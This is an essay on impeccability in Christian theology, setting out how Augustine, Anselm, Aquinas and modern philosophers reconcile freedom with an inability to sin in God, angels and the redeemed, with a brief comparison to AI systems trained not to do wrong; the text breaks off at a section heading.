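# Being unable to sin: God, the redeemed in heaven, and what they imply for AI designed never to do wrong

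## What it means to be unable to sin, and why it seems to threaten freedom

In Christian theology, impeccability is the inability to sin. Sinlessness is a weaker condition that requires only that a person has never sinned. A man who could have lied but never did is sinless in that respect but not impeccable. The Catholic Church teaches that Mary, the mother of Jesus, never sinned, but theologians who accept this still disagree about whether she could have.

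Christian writers ascribe impeccability, the inability to sin, to God, to Christ, to the angels who did not fall with the devil, and to the redeemed, human beings in their final state in heaven. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that God is by nature incapable of striving for evil, while the saints and the holy angels are incapable of it "by the perfection of grace". *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven* (Pawl and Timpe, 2009) quotes that passage along with his remark that Christ's will is fixed on the good but not on any particular good. In *City of God*, Augustine assumed that every Christian knows no new devil will ever arise among the good angels.

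About the redeemed there is little dispute. Pawl and Timpe cite the theologian Simon Gaine, who says that their impeccability belongs to the orthodox idea of heaven "beyond any doubt". Their freedom has less official backing: Pawl and Timpe looked for an ecumenical council that had pronounced on it and found none, although Augustine, Anselm and Aquinas all affirmed it. The problem of heavenly freedom is the difficulty of holding both beliefs together:

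1. The redeemed in heaven have free will.
2. The redeemed in heaven cannot sin.

These sentences conflict only when combined with a third premise, that free will requires being able to choose between good and evil. If that premise is true, the redeemed have no free will, because they cannot choose evil.

The same premise raises a problem about God. Most theologians hold that God is essentially good, meaning that he could not exist without being good. Morriston (1985), in *Is God "Significantly Free?"*, reasons that there is then no possible world, no way things could have been, in which God acts wrongly, so his nature settles what he does whenever anything moral is at stake. If moral goodness requires the freedom to do wrong, it follows that we can praise him at most as we might praise a beautiful sunset. Augustine had seen the inference long before and thought it absurd. He wrote that if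 only someone able to will both good and evil is free, then "God is not free, since he cannot will evil". Timpe (2018), in *The Best Thing in Life is Free*, quotes the line while defending God's freedom against such arguments.

### What free will is supposed to be

Whether being unable to sin conflicts with freedom depends on what free will is. Most writers on heavenly freedom start by defining free will as the control over one's actions that moral responsibility requires. A driver has this control when she turns the wheel to avoid a child, but not when her arm jerks in a seizure.

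Philosophers disagree about what kind of control free will requires. Visala (2022), in the encyclopaedia article *Free Will*, distinguishes two answers. Some philosophers say the control consists in having alternative possibilities, meaning that more than one course of action is open to the agent at the time of acting, as when a shopper can buy a loaf or leave it. Others say it consists in sourcehood, which means being the origin of one's own action. According to tradition, Martin Luther declared that he could do no other than stand by his writings. Even if that was literally true, a sourcehood theorist can count his stand as free if it came from his own conscience.

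A separate disagreement concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. In the theological version, God's will, power or knowledge makes every created event necessary. Compatibilism is the view that an action can be free even if earlier causes determine it. For example, a woman whose upbringing made it certain that she would return a lost wallet may still return it freely. Libertarianism (unrelated to the political doctrine) is the view that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism. A libertarian says that the woman does not return the wallet freely if causes outside her control have always guaranteed that she would.

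The two disagreements are independent. A compatibilist can hold that freedom requires alternatives, and a libertarian can hold that an act is free without them, provided that it arises from the agent's own mind and nothing outside her determines it. Kittle (2018), in *Some Problems of Heavenly Freedom*, argues that for the redeemed the important divide is between theories on which free will requires having a choice about the action and theories on which it does not.

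God's goodness has been used to argue that freedom is compatible with determinism. Timpe lays out the argument this way: God is free and essentially good; libertarian freedom is incompatible with essential goodness; so God must be free in the compatibilist's sense. An atheist could use the same conflict between freedom and essential goodness to argue that there is no God. Timpe, a libertarian, denies the conflict because nothing outside God determines what God does.

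The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga's term "significantly free" has caused a good deal of confusion. He calls a person significantly free when she is free to do something or not do it, and one of these would be right and the other wrong. A shop assistant who is free to steal from the till or leave it alone has significant freedom, but a donor choosing between Oxfam and a local homeless shelter does not, however much depends on the choice, because neither gift would be wrong. By this definition, no essentially good being can be significantly free. Kittle warns against reading "significantly" in its ordinary sense and concluding, without further argument, that the freedom left to God or the redeemed must be unimportant.

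### Four problems of heavenly freedom

Kittle imagines a member of the heavenly choir who cannot sin but sometimes chooses freely between singing and playing the harp, neither of which is wrong. The example shows that two claims about the redeemed, that they are free and that they cannot sin, can both be true, even if free will requires choice. Almost nobody would consider the matter settled, though. Kittle's explanation is that people who discuss "the" problem of heavenly freedom want to reconcile these two claims with some further belief. He finds four such beliefs, and the example helps much less with some than with others.

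**Matching God's own freedom.** One reason for thinking that the redeemed are free is that God is free. On this reasoning, freedom is an attribute that God can share with creatures, and a perfected creature has every such attribute. God will perfect the redeemed, so they will be free. The chorister does have choices, but the choice of the harp looks trivial beside God's choice of whether to create a world and which world to create. Someone who thinks that freedom consists in having choices must therefore show that the redeemed have some choices worth having.

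The triviality disappears if freedom is instead an attraction to what is true and good, as the theologian Servais Pinckaers held, because God and the redeemed then will the same supreme good. But this raises a different difficulty, because the redeemed apparently will that good necessarily, and most people concede that some kinds of necessity destroy freedom. God also wills it necessarily, but a theologian can say that this necessity has its source in God, since he is himself the good he wills, whereas a human being who cannot help willing God is not the source of what she wills.

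**Praising the redeemed for not sinning.** Being able to choose the harp doesn't help here, because that isn't a choice about sinning. If praise requires control, and control requires choice, then the redeemed seem to earn no credit for not doing what they could not have done. Kittle thinks this problem is the less serious one, because nearly everyone who ties freedom to choice already accepts tracing, the view that people can be responsible for an act they could not avoid if their own earlier free choice led to it. His example is Joel, who works from home and asks his spouse to lock up the chocolates and change the Netflix password. Joel cannot eat the chocolates for the rest of the day, but he still deserves some credit for not eating them. If the redeemed brought about their own inability to sin in a comparable way, they can deserve credit too. Whether they did depends on how people become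 holy, which the concept of responsibility doesn't settle.

Claiming that the redeemed are free in the very act of not sinning goes a step further. Timpe reads Augustine and Aquinas as making this claim. Tracing shows that Joel is responsible for going without chocolate, but not that he freely goes without it while the cupboard is locked. Anyone who thinks free will requires a present choice has to deny that he does, and also has to deny that the redeemed freely refrain from sin. Kittle regards this problem as fatal for that position.

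Others avoid it by speaking of derivative freedom, which an unavoidable act inherits from earlier free choices. Pawl and Timpe argue that if free will is just the control that responsibility requires, and the redeemed are responsible for what they now will, then they must be exercising free will now. I think this doesn't yet answer someone who insists on choice, because she can agree that responsibility requires control and add that Joel exercised that control in the morning.

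According to the free will defence, a reply to the problem of evil, God permits evil because free creatures are valuable and may misuse their freedom. But if the redeemed in heaven have a freedom worth having when they choose between playing the harp and singing, God could apparently have given people only choices of that sort from the beginning. The philosopher Michael Martin asked why God did not create a world "that is heavenly in its entirety". Kittle finds Martin's development of the objection careless, because part of it assumes that God leaves the characters of the redeemed unchanged, which few Christians believe. Correcting that assumption does not answer Martin's question. If people on earth and in heaven have the same kind of freedom, a believer who wants to keep the free will defence has to explain why that freedom brings the possibility of sin on earth but not in heaven.

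Pawl and Timpe accept that a compatibilist can say God determines the redeemed never to sin and still leaves them free. But the compatibilist must then give up the free will defence, since God could have done the same for everyone on earth. Kittle doubts that every compatibilist can explain in this way how the redeemed are both free and unable to sin. Classical compatibilists hold that free will requires the ability to do otherwise and that determinism leaves this ability intact. When John lies to Katy, they say, he was able to tell the truth, even though earlier causes made it impossible that he would. By the same reasoning, the redeemed are still able to sin even if God decrees that they never will, so the decree makes them sinless but not impeccable.

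A classical compatibilist might answer that "cannot sin" means only that sin is impossible given the decree. But in that sense John could not have told the truth either, so she must explain why "cannot" has a different meaning in heaven than on earth. A compatibilist who does not require choice avoids this objection. Kittle points out, however, that she avoids it because she has dropped the choice requirement, which a libertarian can also do.

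### Those who deny that the redeemed are impeccable

A few Christian writers have preferred to deny that the redeemed become unable to sin. Augustine reports that Origen, the third-century theologian, believed that souls pass endlessly between happiness and misery at fixed periods of ages, so that even the saints fall back into suffering. Augustine says the Church condemned this theory, and he complains that it offers the saints a false happiness with "no fearless assurance of eternal blessedness".

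The modern defender of the view is Donnelly, a philosopher at the University of San Diego. In *Heavenly Eviction*, a 2006 magazine article, he argues that Christians who believe that Lucifer and his followers fell from heaven should not rule out human expulsions. He also finds it odd that believers use libertarian free will to explain evil on earth but abandon it when they describe heaven. He thinks expulsions would be rare, because the redeemed arrive with good characters and live among people who love them, and God would overlook a momentary lapse. Only a lasting immoral attitude would be grounds for expulsion. Donnelly imagines a widow who reaches heaven and learns that her husband is not there. Her grief and even her anger are forgivable, but if they hardened into permanent resentment of God, he could send her to hell or annihilate her.

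Augustine's main argument against any such view starts from his claim that perfect happiness consists of uninterrupted enjoyment of God and certain knowledge that this enjoyment will last forever. Pawl and Timpe reconstruct the reasoning with two people who experience the same joys in heaven. One knows that she will always be there, and the other knows that he may someday have to leave. She is happier than he is. Since heaven is a state of ultimate happiness, and he could be happier, he is not in heaven after all.

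One might object that many Christians believe some of the redeemed are happier than others, so those on a lower level could always be happier. Pawl and Timpe reply that each of the redeemed is as happy as a person of her character can be. Uncertainty, by contrast, would spoil the happiness of anyone at any level.

Augustine also applies the argument from certainty to the fallen angels. He concludes that they never had full blessedness, because they could not have been certain of keeping a happiness that was going to end. He says something similar about the first human beings, who were blessed in Paradise without knowing how long it would last. If he is right, Lucifer's fall is no precedent for a fall from the final state of the redeemed. Kittle makes the related complaint that Donnelly assumes free will always includes the ability to sin and hardly engages with how theologians distinguish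 humanity's first condition from its last.

However, Augustine's argument does not show that the redeemed are unable to sin. It requires only that they will never fall and that they know this. A person could have that assurance and still be able to sin, if God foresaw that she never would and told her so. The argument gives good reason to reject Origen's cycles and Donnelly's evictions, but anyone who says that the redeemed *cannot* sin needs a further reason and must explain what makes sin impossible for them.

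The proposals offer five explanations of why an agent might be unable to sin. She may be unable to sin by nature, as Aquinas says of God. She may see the good so clearly that nothing else could attract her. Many theologians expect this of the beatific vision, the direct knowledge of God that the redeemed are said to enjoy. God may protect her from every occasion of sin. She may have formed, through her own choices, a character that rules out sin. Or someone else may have designed her to be unable to sin.

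Theologians have imagined agents designed to be unable to sin, and companies now train AI systems with the aim that they will not do wrong. If a company fully succeeded, the system's good conduct would be its maker's work. Morriston imagined a similar case in which God created "innocent automata" with an irresistible will to do what is right. He thought they could be kind and compassionate but, by the standards of the free will defence, would still not be morally good.

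## Augustine and Anselm on freedom without the power to sin

Augustine, bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa until his death in 430, ended *City of God* with a chapter on life in heaven, in which he compares Adam's will with that of the redeemed. Adam was able not to sin, but he was also able to sin. The redeemed will be unable to sin, and Augustine calls theirs the superior freedom. He draws a parallel with death. Adam was able not to die, since he would have lived forever if he had not sinned, but he was also able to die. The redeemed will be unable to die, and nobody would say that this makes them less alive than Adam.

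The parallel proves little by itself, because many people think that being free includes being able to choose wrongly, while few think that being alive includes being able to die. Augustine's main reason for ranking the last freedom higher is that the redeemed will no longer delight in sin, so nothing in them will pull against their love of what is good. A man who has given up gambling may still feel a tug whenever he passes a betting shop. If the tug disappears for good, he may be unable to bring himself to go in, but he would hardly call himself less free.

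Augustine also points out that people cannot want to be unhappy, although they often want things that will make them so. Nobody infers from this that they have no will or that their will is not free. He says the redeemed will be just as unable to want wickedness. The comparison shows that we want at least one thing necessarily without feeling any loss of freedom, but not that we deserve credit for wanting it. We don't praise people for wanting to be happy. Augustine can accept part of this objection, because he says that the first freedom was suited to earning merit and the last is suited to enjoying the reward. On his view, the redeemed refrain from sin freely but no longer earn anything by it.

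Augustine, like Aquinas after him, distinguishes God's natural inability to sin from the inability that the redeemed receive as a gift. Henderson (2017), in *Impeccability and perfect virtue*, adds that human beings who once sinned gain this inability at some point and cannot sin from then on. Aquinas explains the gift by what the redeemed see when they see God.

### Two kinds of help

Later theologians arranged Augustine's remarks into a scheme of four states. In the version on the Reformed theology website Monergism, human beings before the fall were able to sin and able not to sin. After the fall they are "not able not to sin". People renewed by grace are able not to sin, and the redeemed in heaven are unable to sin. The last chapter of *City of God* contrasts only Adam's condition with the final one. Augustine describes the intermediate conditions in a late work, *On Rebuke and Grace*.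 He says there that free will is sufficient for evil but not for good unless God helps it, and that even people renewed by grace commit some sins without noticing, which is why they ask for forgiveness every day.

*On Rebuke and Grace* distinguishes Adam from the saints by the kind of help God gives them. Nobody can live without food, but having food will not keep a man alive if he is determined to die. Happiness, by contrast, makes a man happy as soon as God gives it to him. God's help to Adam was like food. Adam needed it to remain good, and with it he could have done so if he wanted to, but God left the wanting to him. God gives the people he has chosen for salvation help that also makes them want to remain good. They love the good so ardently that they "cannot help persevering".

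As a result, angels and human beings become impeccable in different ways. Some angels fell by their own free will, and the others stood firm by theirs. God rewarded those who stood firm by making them unable to fall and letting them know it. Adam could have earned this reward too, but Augustine says that because Adam sinned, what would have been a reward is now a gift of grace to those whom God rescues. A holy angel therefore owes his inability to sin partly to something he did when he could have done otherwise, while a redeemed human being owes hers to grace. Augustine does expect the redeemed to receive different degrees of honour according to their merits, but he says that their good works are really God's. The modern accounts that trace impeccability to a person's earlier free choices therefore fit his angels much better than his redeemed humans.

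Augustine also believed that Christ's human will was unable to sin because of its union with God, which Christ's human nature had done nothing to deserve. He regarded this as the clearest example of grace and did not think it made Christ any less good.

### Augustine against Julian

Julian of Eclanum, an Italian bishop, attacked Augustine's account on behalf of the Pelagians, who held that human beings have the power to avoid sin. He defined free choice as the possibility of committing sin or refraining from it. On this definition, the fallen human beings Augustine describes are not free, because they cannot refrain from sin without special help, and it is hard to see how God could justly punish them. Augustine replied, in the line Timpe quotes, that God would then not be free, because he cannot will evil.

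Augustine had already used the argument against Pelagius himself. Pelagius reasoned that since not sinning is "ours", we must be able both to sin and to avoid sin. Augustine answers in *Of Nature and Grace* that not wanting to be unhappy is ours too, yet we cannot want to be unhappy. Not sinning belongs to God far more than to us, and no one would infer that God is able to sin. So an action or a refusal can be someone's own even though the opposite is impossible for him.

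Julian could give up the general definition and defend a narrower one, on which God's freedom is of another kind and creatures who face reward and punishment must be able either to sin or to refrain. Augustine's example of God doesn't refute this claim. Augustine partly agrees with it, since he thinks that Adam's freedom, which included the ability to sin, was the kind suited to earning merit. But he denies that Adam's descendants still have the same power to avoid sin that Adam had.

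### Whether Augustine was a compatibilist

Modern interpreters disagree about whether Augustine was a compatibilist. Pawl and Timpe list Lynne Rudder Baker, Christopher Kirwan and Katherin Rogers among those who say he was, and Eleonore Stump and Thomas Williams among those who say he was not. Pawl and Timpe add that he may have changed his mind during his long career, and at least one of them believes he did.

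There is some evidence that Augustine changed how he used the word "voluntary". According to *Free to Say No*, a study of his views on the will, he calls an act voluntary in *On True Religion* only if the person is free to do it or not. By the time he wrote the *Retractations*, near the end of his life, he counts any act of will as voluntary, even one the person could not avoid.

*On Rebuke and Grace* also belongs to his last years, and it contains material for both readings. A libertarian could accept everything it says about Adam: God enabled him to persevere, did not make him want to, and justly blamed him when he failed. The passage on the apostle Peter supports the other reading. Christ had prayed that Peter's faith would not fail. Augustine thinks it absurd to suggest that Peter's faith could have failed anyway if Peter had wanted it to, because Christ was praying for Peter's will itself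 to be free, strong and invincible. He concludes that the human will obtains freedom through grace, not grace through freedom.

Someone who shares Stump's reading might say that God heals the wills of the saints and leaves their choices to them. This view is hard to reconcile with Augustine's statement that grace causes them "even to will". At least for the saints in the late works, Baker and Rogers seem to have the better case. It doesn't follow that God determines every choice the redeemed make, since Augustine says only that God's gift rules out their sinning.

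### Anselm's definition of freedom

Anselm wrote two dialogues on free will while at the monastery of Bec in Normandy, before he became archbishop of Canterbury (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Anselm of Canterbury*). In the earlier one, *On Free Will*, a student asks why anyone needs grace if free will is the ability to sin or not to sin and people always have it. The teacher rejects this definition at once. He argues, as Augustine did, that God and the good angels cannot sin and that it would be impious to say they have no free will.

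The student then tries the reply that was open to Julian, that the freedom of God and the angels might differ from ours. The teacher grants that their free will differs from ours in some respects, but he insists that "freedom" must have one definition, just as "animal" means the same thing whether we apply it to a horse or a sparrow. If God is free and cannot sin, the ability to sin cannot be part of that definition.

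The teacher has a second argument, which proceeds by comparison:

1. A person who has what is fitting and beneficial for him, and cannot lose it, is freer than one who can lose it and fall into what is shameful and harmful.
2. Sin is always shameful and harmful.
3. So a will that cannot turn from uprightness to sin is freer than a will that can.
4. So the power to sin reduces freedom when a will has it and increases freedom when a will lacks it.
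5. A power that reduces freedom is neither freedom nor a part of it.

Anselm uses "uprightness" ("rectitude" in many translations) to mean willing what one ought to will. The student first thinks that a will capable of both good and evil must be freer, but he gives this up rather quickly. The argument depends mostly on its first step, where Anselm may seem to have replaced freedom with security. A man whose bank won't let him withdraw his savings can't squander them, and he may be better off, but we would normally call him less free than a man who can spend his money as he likes.

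Anselm answers this in his later chapters. The bank blocks something that the man may want to do, whereas nothing outside the will holds its uprightness in place or can remove it. Someone who lies to save his life is not forced to abandon the truth, because he lies out of a stronger desire to live than to be truthful. Even God cannot take uprightness away. To be upright is to will what God wants one to will, so in removing it God would want a person not to will what he wants that person to will, which is contradictory. A will can lose its uprightness only by its own consent. If freedom means that nothing can overpower the will, then a will that can no longer give this consent is safe from the one remaining threat and is, in a clear sense, freer.

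The student objects that the devil and Adam used the power to sin when they sinned. If that power is foreign to free will, it seems that they did not sin freely and so must have sinned by necessity. The teacher answers in the second chapter that they did sin through free will, since nothing forced them, but not through what made it free, which was their power to refrain. A surgeon who carelessly injures a patient, for comparison, does so while practising surgery, but carelessness is no part of surgical skill. In the same way, the power to sin explains how free creatures could go wrong, but not what made them free.

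In chapter 3 Anselm asks why God gave freedom to the first angels and human beings, and concludes by elimination that it was so they could keep the uprightness of will they already had. They could not have used freedom to acquire uprightness by themselves, because they had nothing that they did not receive, and they did not need it to receive uprightness later, because God created them upright. God did not give them freedom to abandon uprightness, because that would be sinning, or to recover it after a fall, because that prospect would have made them careless about keeping it. They also had to keep uprightness because it is right and not for some further benefit, since Anselm defines justice as uprightness of will kept for its own sake. He therefore defines freedom as the power to keep uprightness of will for its own sake.

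This definition covers God, the angels and the redeemed, none of whom needs to be able to sin to meet it. It also covers sinners, because Anselm distinguishes having a power from being in a position to use it. A man with good eyes has the power to see a mountain even when it is dark or there is no mountain nearby. Sinners still have reason and will, with which they could keep uprightness if they had it. They are free because nobody could rob them of uprightness, but they are also slaves because they threw it away and cannot recover it unless God restores it. Anselm describes this slavery as an inability not to sin, which is the second condition in the four-state scheme.

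A drawback of the definition is that we learn little about what people can do from knowing that they are free. By Anselm's reasoning, the damned are still free, although they lack uprightness and cannot recover it. We therefore can't infer from their free will whether they can now do anything right.

Anselm does exclude some creatures that behave well. A dog that loves its young and the master who feeds it has a kind of upright will, but it keeps this uprightness by nature, not because it is right. In a related remark that Briancesco discusses, Anselm says that a falling stone does what it ought to do, but no one calls it just, because justice deserves praise and the stone does not act willingly. Anselm excludes the stone because it has no will and the dog because it does not grasp uprightness as a reason for acting, not because they lack the power to do wrong.

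### The angel built in stages

In the second dialogue, *On the Fall of the Devil*, written between 1080 and 1086, Anselm takes up a problem that Augustine had raised about Adam. If Adam failed to persevere because God did not give him perseverance, it is hard to see how the failure was his fault. Anselm asks the same question about an angel who had no body, no tempter and every reason to love God.

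In chapter 12 the teacher imagines God making an angel in stages. At the first stage the angel is equipped to will but does not yet will anything. He cannot move himself to will something, because he would already have to will to do so. God must therefore give him his first act of will.

Suppose God gave an angel only the will to be happy. In chapter 13 Anselm says that such an angel would want as much happiness as he could conceive of, even wanting to be like God. If he could not have the higher pleasures, he would want the lower ones. Whatever he wanted, he would want it for the sake of happiness and would be unable to want otherwise. His will would not be unjust, because he would only be doing what God had made him do, but it would not be just either.

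In the next chapter, Anselm considers an angel to whom God has given only the will for uprightness. This angel would want only what is fitting, but Anselm says he would not be just either, again because he could not will anything else. God therefore has to give the angel both wills, so that he wants to be happy and also wants to be happy only in the right way. Analytic Scholasticism's *Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness* (2013) summarizes Anselm's conclusion as the claim that a rational creature has free will only if it has two dispositions and can will in accordance with either. The will for uprightness restrains the desire for happiness, but the angel can still pursue happiness too far.

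In chapter 18 Anselm applies this to the angels who did not fall. God gave them their justice, but Anselm says they also gave it to themselves, because they could have abandoned it and did not. He uses "gave" in an extended sense, as we sometimes do when we say that a man gave his brother a house because he let him keep it when he could have claimed it for himself. If the angels had never been able to abandon their justice, they could not have given it to themselves even in this sense.

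### Whether the two dialogues agree

*On Free Will* says that a will is freer if it cannot lose its uprightness. *On the Fall of the Devil* says that an angel who could only will uprightly would not even be just. The two claims cannot be fully reconciled by saying that the first is about freedom and the second about justice, because Anselm defines freedom by reference to justice. The angel who can only will uprightly seems to keep his uprightness for its own sake, so by the definitions in *On Free Will* he should be both free and just.

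Anselm's example of the dog suggests a better answer. He distinguishes keeping uprightness "just naturally" from keeping it for its own sake. Unlike the dog, an angel to whom God had given a single will would understand what uprightness is, but he would follow it as automatically as the dog follows its affection. He would have uprightness without doing anything that counts as keeping it. Anselm does not make this connection himself, so it is at best a plausible way of reading the two works together.

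Rogers reads Augustine as a compatibilist and Anselm as a libertarian. On her reading, Anselm's underlying requirement for freedom is that a choice come from the agent himself. God meets this requirement without having alternatives, because everything he is comes from himself. A creature receives its existence, its powers and even its desires from God. It can contribute only by holding on to one of two God-given desires when they conflict, and for that it must be able to hold on to either. The ability to sin is therefore no part of freedom as such, as *On Free Will* says, but a creature needs it at some time if its uprightness is to be its own. The last chapter of *On Free Will* supports Rogers on one point, because it distinguishes God's free will, which is "from itself", from the free will that angels and human beings receive.

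Sandra Visser and Thomas Williams also think Anselm cares about where an action originates, but they define freedom in his account as a power of self-initiated action and treat alternatives as secondary. This explains more simply why the good angels are still free now that they cannot fall. They still act from their own motive, and nothing else pushes them. However, the same is true of the angel with only the will for uprightness, after God has made him. To explain why he isn't just, Visser and Williams have to say that his action really began with God. That brings them close to Rogers, because the good angels, unlike this angel, could once have chosen differently.

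Rogers's interpretation faces a more serious difficulty in explaining the choice itself. If God gave every angel both desires, something must explain why one angel held on to uprightness and another let it go. The "hard problem" of the devil's fall, as Wood calls it, is to explain how the devil's choice could be free and morally significant. Wood's model borrows from the economic theory of consumer preference and uses the relative strength of Satan's desires to show how disobeying God could be rational from Satan's point of view. This approach has support in *On Free Will*, where Anselm says that a will lets go of what it wants less when something it wants more becomes available. But if God also fixed how strong each desire would be, the devil's choice seems to come from God.

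Anselm would probably deny that God fixed how strongly a person wants something, since that depends partly on how the will uses its strength. He compares the will to a strong man who holds a bull fast but lets a ram escape. The man is equally strong both times but uses less of his strength on the ram. Near the end of *On the Fall of the Devil*, the student asks why the devil willed as he did, and the teacher answers that he did so only because he willed it. This fits Rogers's libertarian reading well. It also means that Anselm can explain why the good angels deserve praise and the devil blame only by saying that each of them chose.

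The reconciliation works best for angels. Human beings have lost their uprightness, and Anselm considers it a greater miracle for God to restore it than to raise a dead man. Someone who has had it restored might still meet the condition in chapter 18, if she could abandon it again during her life but does not. But here Anselm's account conflicts with *On Rebuke and Grace*, where Augustine says that God's help makes the saints unable to do anything but persevere. If he is right, they never had a real opportunity to abandon their uprightness, and they did not give it to themselves even in Anselm's extended sense.

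Infants who die soon after baptism are the hardest case. Augustine is certain that God brings them into heaven. There they will be upright and unable to lose their uprightness, although they never had a chance to abandon it. Anselm could say that they have both wills, unlike his half-made angel, and that they keep uprightness for its own sake once they understand it. But he held that the half-made angel was not just, since it could not have willed otherwise, and the infants never could have either.

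## God: unable to do wrong by nature

Like the infants in Augustine's heaven, God never had a chance to abandon his uprightness. Anselm did not think this made God unfree, but it does seem to make God less than omnipotent. If God can't lie, then any healthy adult can do something that an all-powerful being cannot.

### Whether an omnipotent being can sin

Aquinas answers this objection in the *Summa Theologiae*'s article on God's omnipotence. He argues that to sin is to fall short of a perfect action, so being able to sin means being able to fall short, which is incompatible with omnipotence. God's omnipotence is therefore the reason he cannot sin. Similarly, a chess player who never overlooks a threat cannot blunder as her opponents do, but nobody thinks this makes her a less complete player.

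Aquinas also had to explain why Aristotle had written that God can deliberately do bad things. One of his suggestions is that Aristotle meant only that God could do them if he willed to. A conditional like this can be true even if both of its parts are impossible. Aquinas's example is that if a man is a donkey, he has four feet.

Nelson Pike, an American philosopher, argued in 1969 that God is able to do wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* summarises his argument. God cannot create a square circle, because the description contradicts itself. But there is no contradiction in describing a flood that drowns a village for no good reason, so a being of unlimited power should be able to send one. Pike also thought that a morally perfect person must be able to do wrong and have the strength of character not to.

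Kittle (2016), in *Possibilities for Divine Freedom*, explains that for Pike it is contradictory to say that whoever bears the title "God" sins, and that God's character also rules out sinning. But the individual who bears the title still has the "creative power" to sin. Similarly, a cook who could never bring herself to serve spoiled fish still has the power to serve it if she has the fish and a plate.

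Aquinas's argument assumes that every wrong action is a kind of failure. This is easier to accept about a man who means to keep his temper and loses it than about a poisoner who plans carefully and gets exactly what he wanted. Aquinas can reply that the poisoner's will still failed, because a will exists to pursue what is good and his missed it. Someone who thinks the will is equally suited to good and evil has no reason to agree that the murder is a failure of power.

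Pike assumes that a person can have an ability that his character guarantees he will never use. He says that we have "complete assurance" that God will not use his ability to sin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to rule out any possible world in which God uses it, yet Pike insists that such worlds exist. If they do, God could have been bad, and his goodness is not essential to him. If they don't, it is hard to see what the ability consists of. Kittle adds that Pike finds the ability only by ignoring everything about God except his creative power. That may be acceptable for measuring power, but Kittle argues that the abilities that matter for free will are those a person has when all his characteristics are taken into account.

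The philosopher Thomas Talbott argued in 1988 that God can be essentially good and still have the power to do wrong. Suppose God ensures that good outweighs evil in every possible world. It is then a necessary truth that good outweighs evil, just as it is that two and two make four. But God does nothing to make two and two equal four, whereas the balance of good over evil depends on what he does. Talbott concludes that God has the power to upset the balance and would do so if he wanted to, although he could not possibly want to. William Rowe, a leading critic of the idea that God is free, dismissed this as "language gone on holiday". Talbott's example does show that God can be responsible for one necessary truth and not for another, but not that he could have made either of them false.

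T. J. Mawson, an Oxford philosopher, develops Aquinas's answer without assuming that every sin is a failure. He says that the ability to do wrong is a power only for someone who wants something and reasonably believes he can get it only by acting wrongly. A starving man who cannot steal, for example, lacks a way of getting food. God never needs to steal, so for him the ability would only be a liability. Mawson therefore argues in *Freedom, human and divine* that being unable to be less than perfectly good would reduce our power and freedom but does not reduce God's.

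Morriston had argued that many believers cannot accept Aquinas's answer without undermining their other views. Mawson (2002), in *Reply to Morriston*, quotes his reason, which is that these believers are libertarians who say that human freedom includes the power to choose what one knows to be evil. They also rely on the free will defence, and if that power is only a liability, it is hard to say why God gave it to us. Mawson's own distinction partly answers this objection, because the same ability can be a power in needy creatures and a liability in God. But these believers must still explain why it was worth making creatures who could use that ability.

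Others would rather revise the list of God's attributes. Peter Geach recommended giving up omnipotence, and Morriston suggested that the best possible being might be morally perfect and only as powerful as moral perfection allows. Believers who mainly want to be sure God can carry out his purposes would lose very little by this, since his purposes never require him to sin.

### Freedom without the ability to do wrong

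Even if God's inability to sin takes nothing from his power, it might still make him unfree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a minority of recent writers think that God always needs alternative possibilities to act freely. The majority have proposed several other accounts of what his freedom consists in, and many of these writers combine more than one.

One proposal is that God is free because nothing outside him constrains him the way walls and guards constrain a prisoner. Brian Leftow defends this claim in the most detail, in a 2023 work. He thinks that logic and mathematics arise from God's own nature, and that even if they don't, they only mark where possibilities end. He argues that the past does not constrain God either, because time is God's creation if God is outside it and a consequence of God's nature if God is in it. He also argues that free creatures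 do not constrain God, since God permits whatever they do and could stop keeping them in existence.

Freedom must require more than the absence of outside constraints, because a particle that decays at random is also unconstrained. Thomas Senor therefore explains God's freedom by how God responds to reasons. Human beings overlook reasons, misjudge their weight, or fail to do what they know they should. God sees every reason for and against an action, knows which are weightier, and acts accordingly. If the reasons are decisive, he could not have acted otherwise, but Senor and others regard this as a sign of perfect freedom. Richard Swinburne defines a perfectly free person as one whose actions are governed by reason alone.

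Edward Wierenga, Talbott and Timpe emphasise sourcehood, the idea that God is the ultimate source of his actions because nothing else causes him to act. Philosophers often describe this as agent causation, in which the agent himself, rather than any event or state of mind, causes the action. Rebekah Rice has objected that agent causation fits badly with acting for reasons. If the only explanation of why God formed an intention is that he exercised his power to form it, his reasons have no obvious role.

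Talbott (2009), in *God, Freedom, and Human Agency*, tries to avoid this difficulty. He counts God as the cause of his own actions simply because they reflect his own rational judgement, have no sufficient cause outside him, and are not due to chance. He thinks such a God would be the freest possible being. He also offers a sufficient condition for people to act freely, which is that they are rational enough to judge which available action is best, reasonably judge one to be best, and do it for that reason.

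Talbott argues that having alternatives can be a sign that someone is not free. He imagines a young man with schizophrenia, standing in the kitchen with a butcher's knife, who in a moment of delusion comes to believe that his mother is an invader from space. It is now psychologically possible for him to kill her or to spare her, and he has this choice only because he is deluded. A mother who finds it unthinkable to abandon her baby has no such choice, but it would be odd to say she looks after the child unfreely.

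Rowe answered with the example of a boy whose teacher gives him an electric shock whenever he fails to say "Yes sir!" to an order. Eventually the boy cannot help saying it, and nobody would call his response free. Talbott agrees but says the boy differs from the mother because the boy makes no judgement about whether to say the words. An alcoholic who judges it best to refuse a drink but cannot do so is unfree because he is unable to follow his own judgement, whereas the mother is only unable to act against hers.

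Talbott then changes Rowe's example. The boy learns what his teachers have done to him and joins a plot to expose them, which will succeed only if he keeps saying "Yes sir!" for several weeks. He wants the plot to succeed so badly that he could not bring himself to stay silent. After a few days the conditioning wears off, and he says the words only for the sake of the plot. Most people would probably say he now speaks freely, although he is as unable to do otherwise as before. The example supports well Talbott's claim that the source of an inability matters more than the inability itself.

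The theologian Jesse Couenhoven follows Augustine, who wrote of a "blessed necessity" by which God cannot be unjust. Couenhoven understands freedom as the ability to see what is good, love it and pursue it, so a perfectly free person could not do evil. He considers this a reason to be a compatibilist. Timpe agrees that freedom and goodness are connected but says that a libertarian can accept this too. He holds that created persons need undetermined choices at some point in their lives because otherwise their characters would come entirely from outside them, but that God does not face this danger.

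### The case for requiring alternatives

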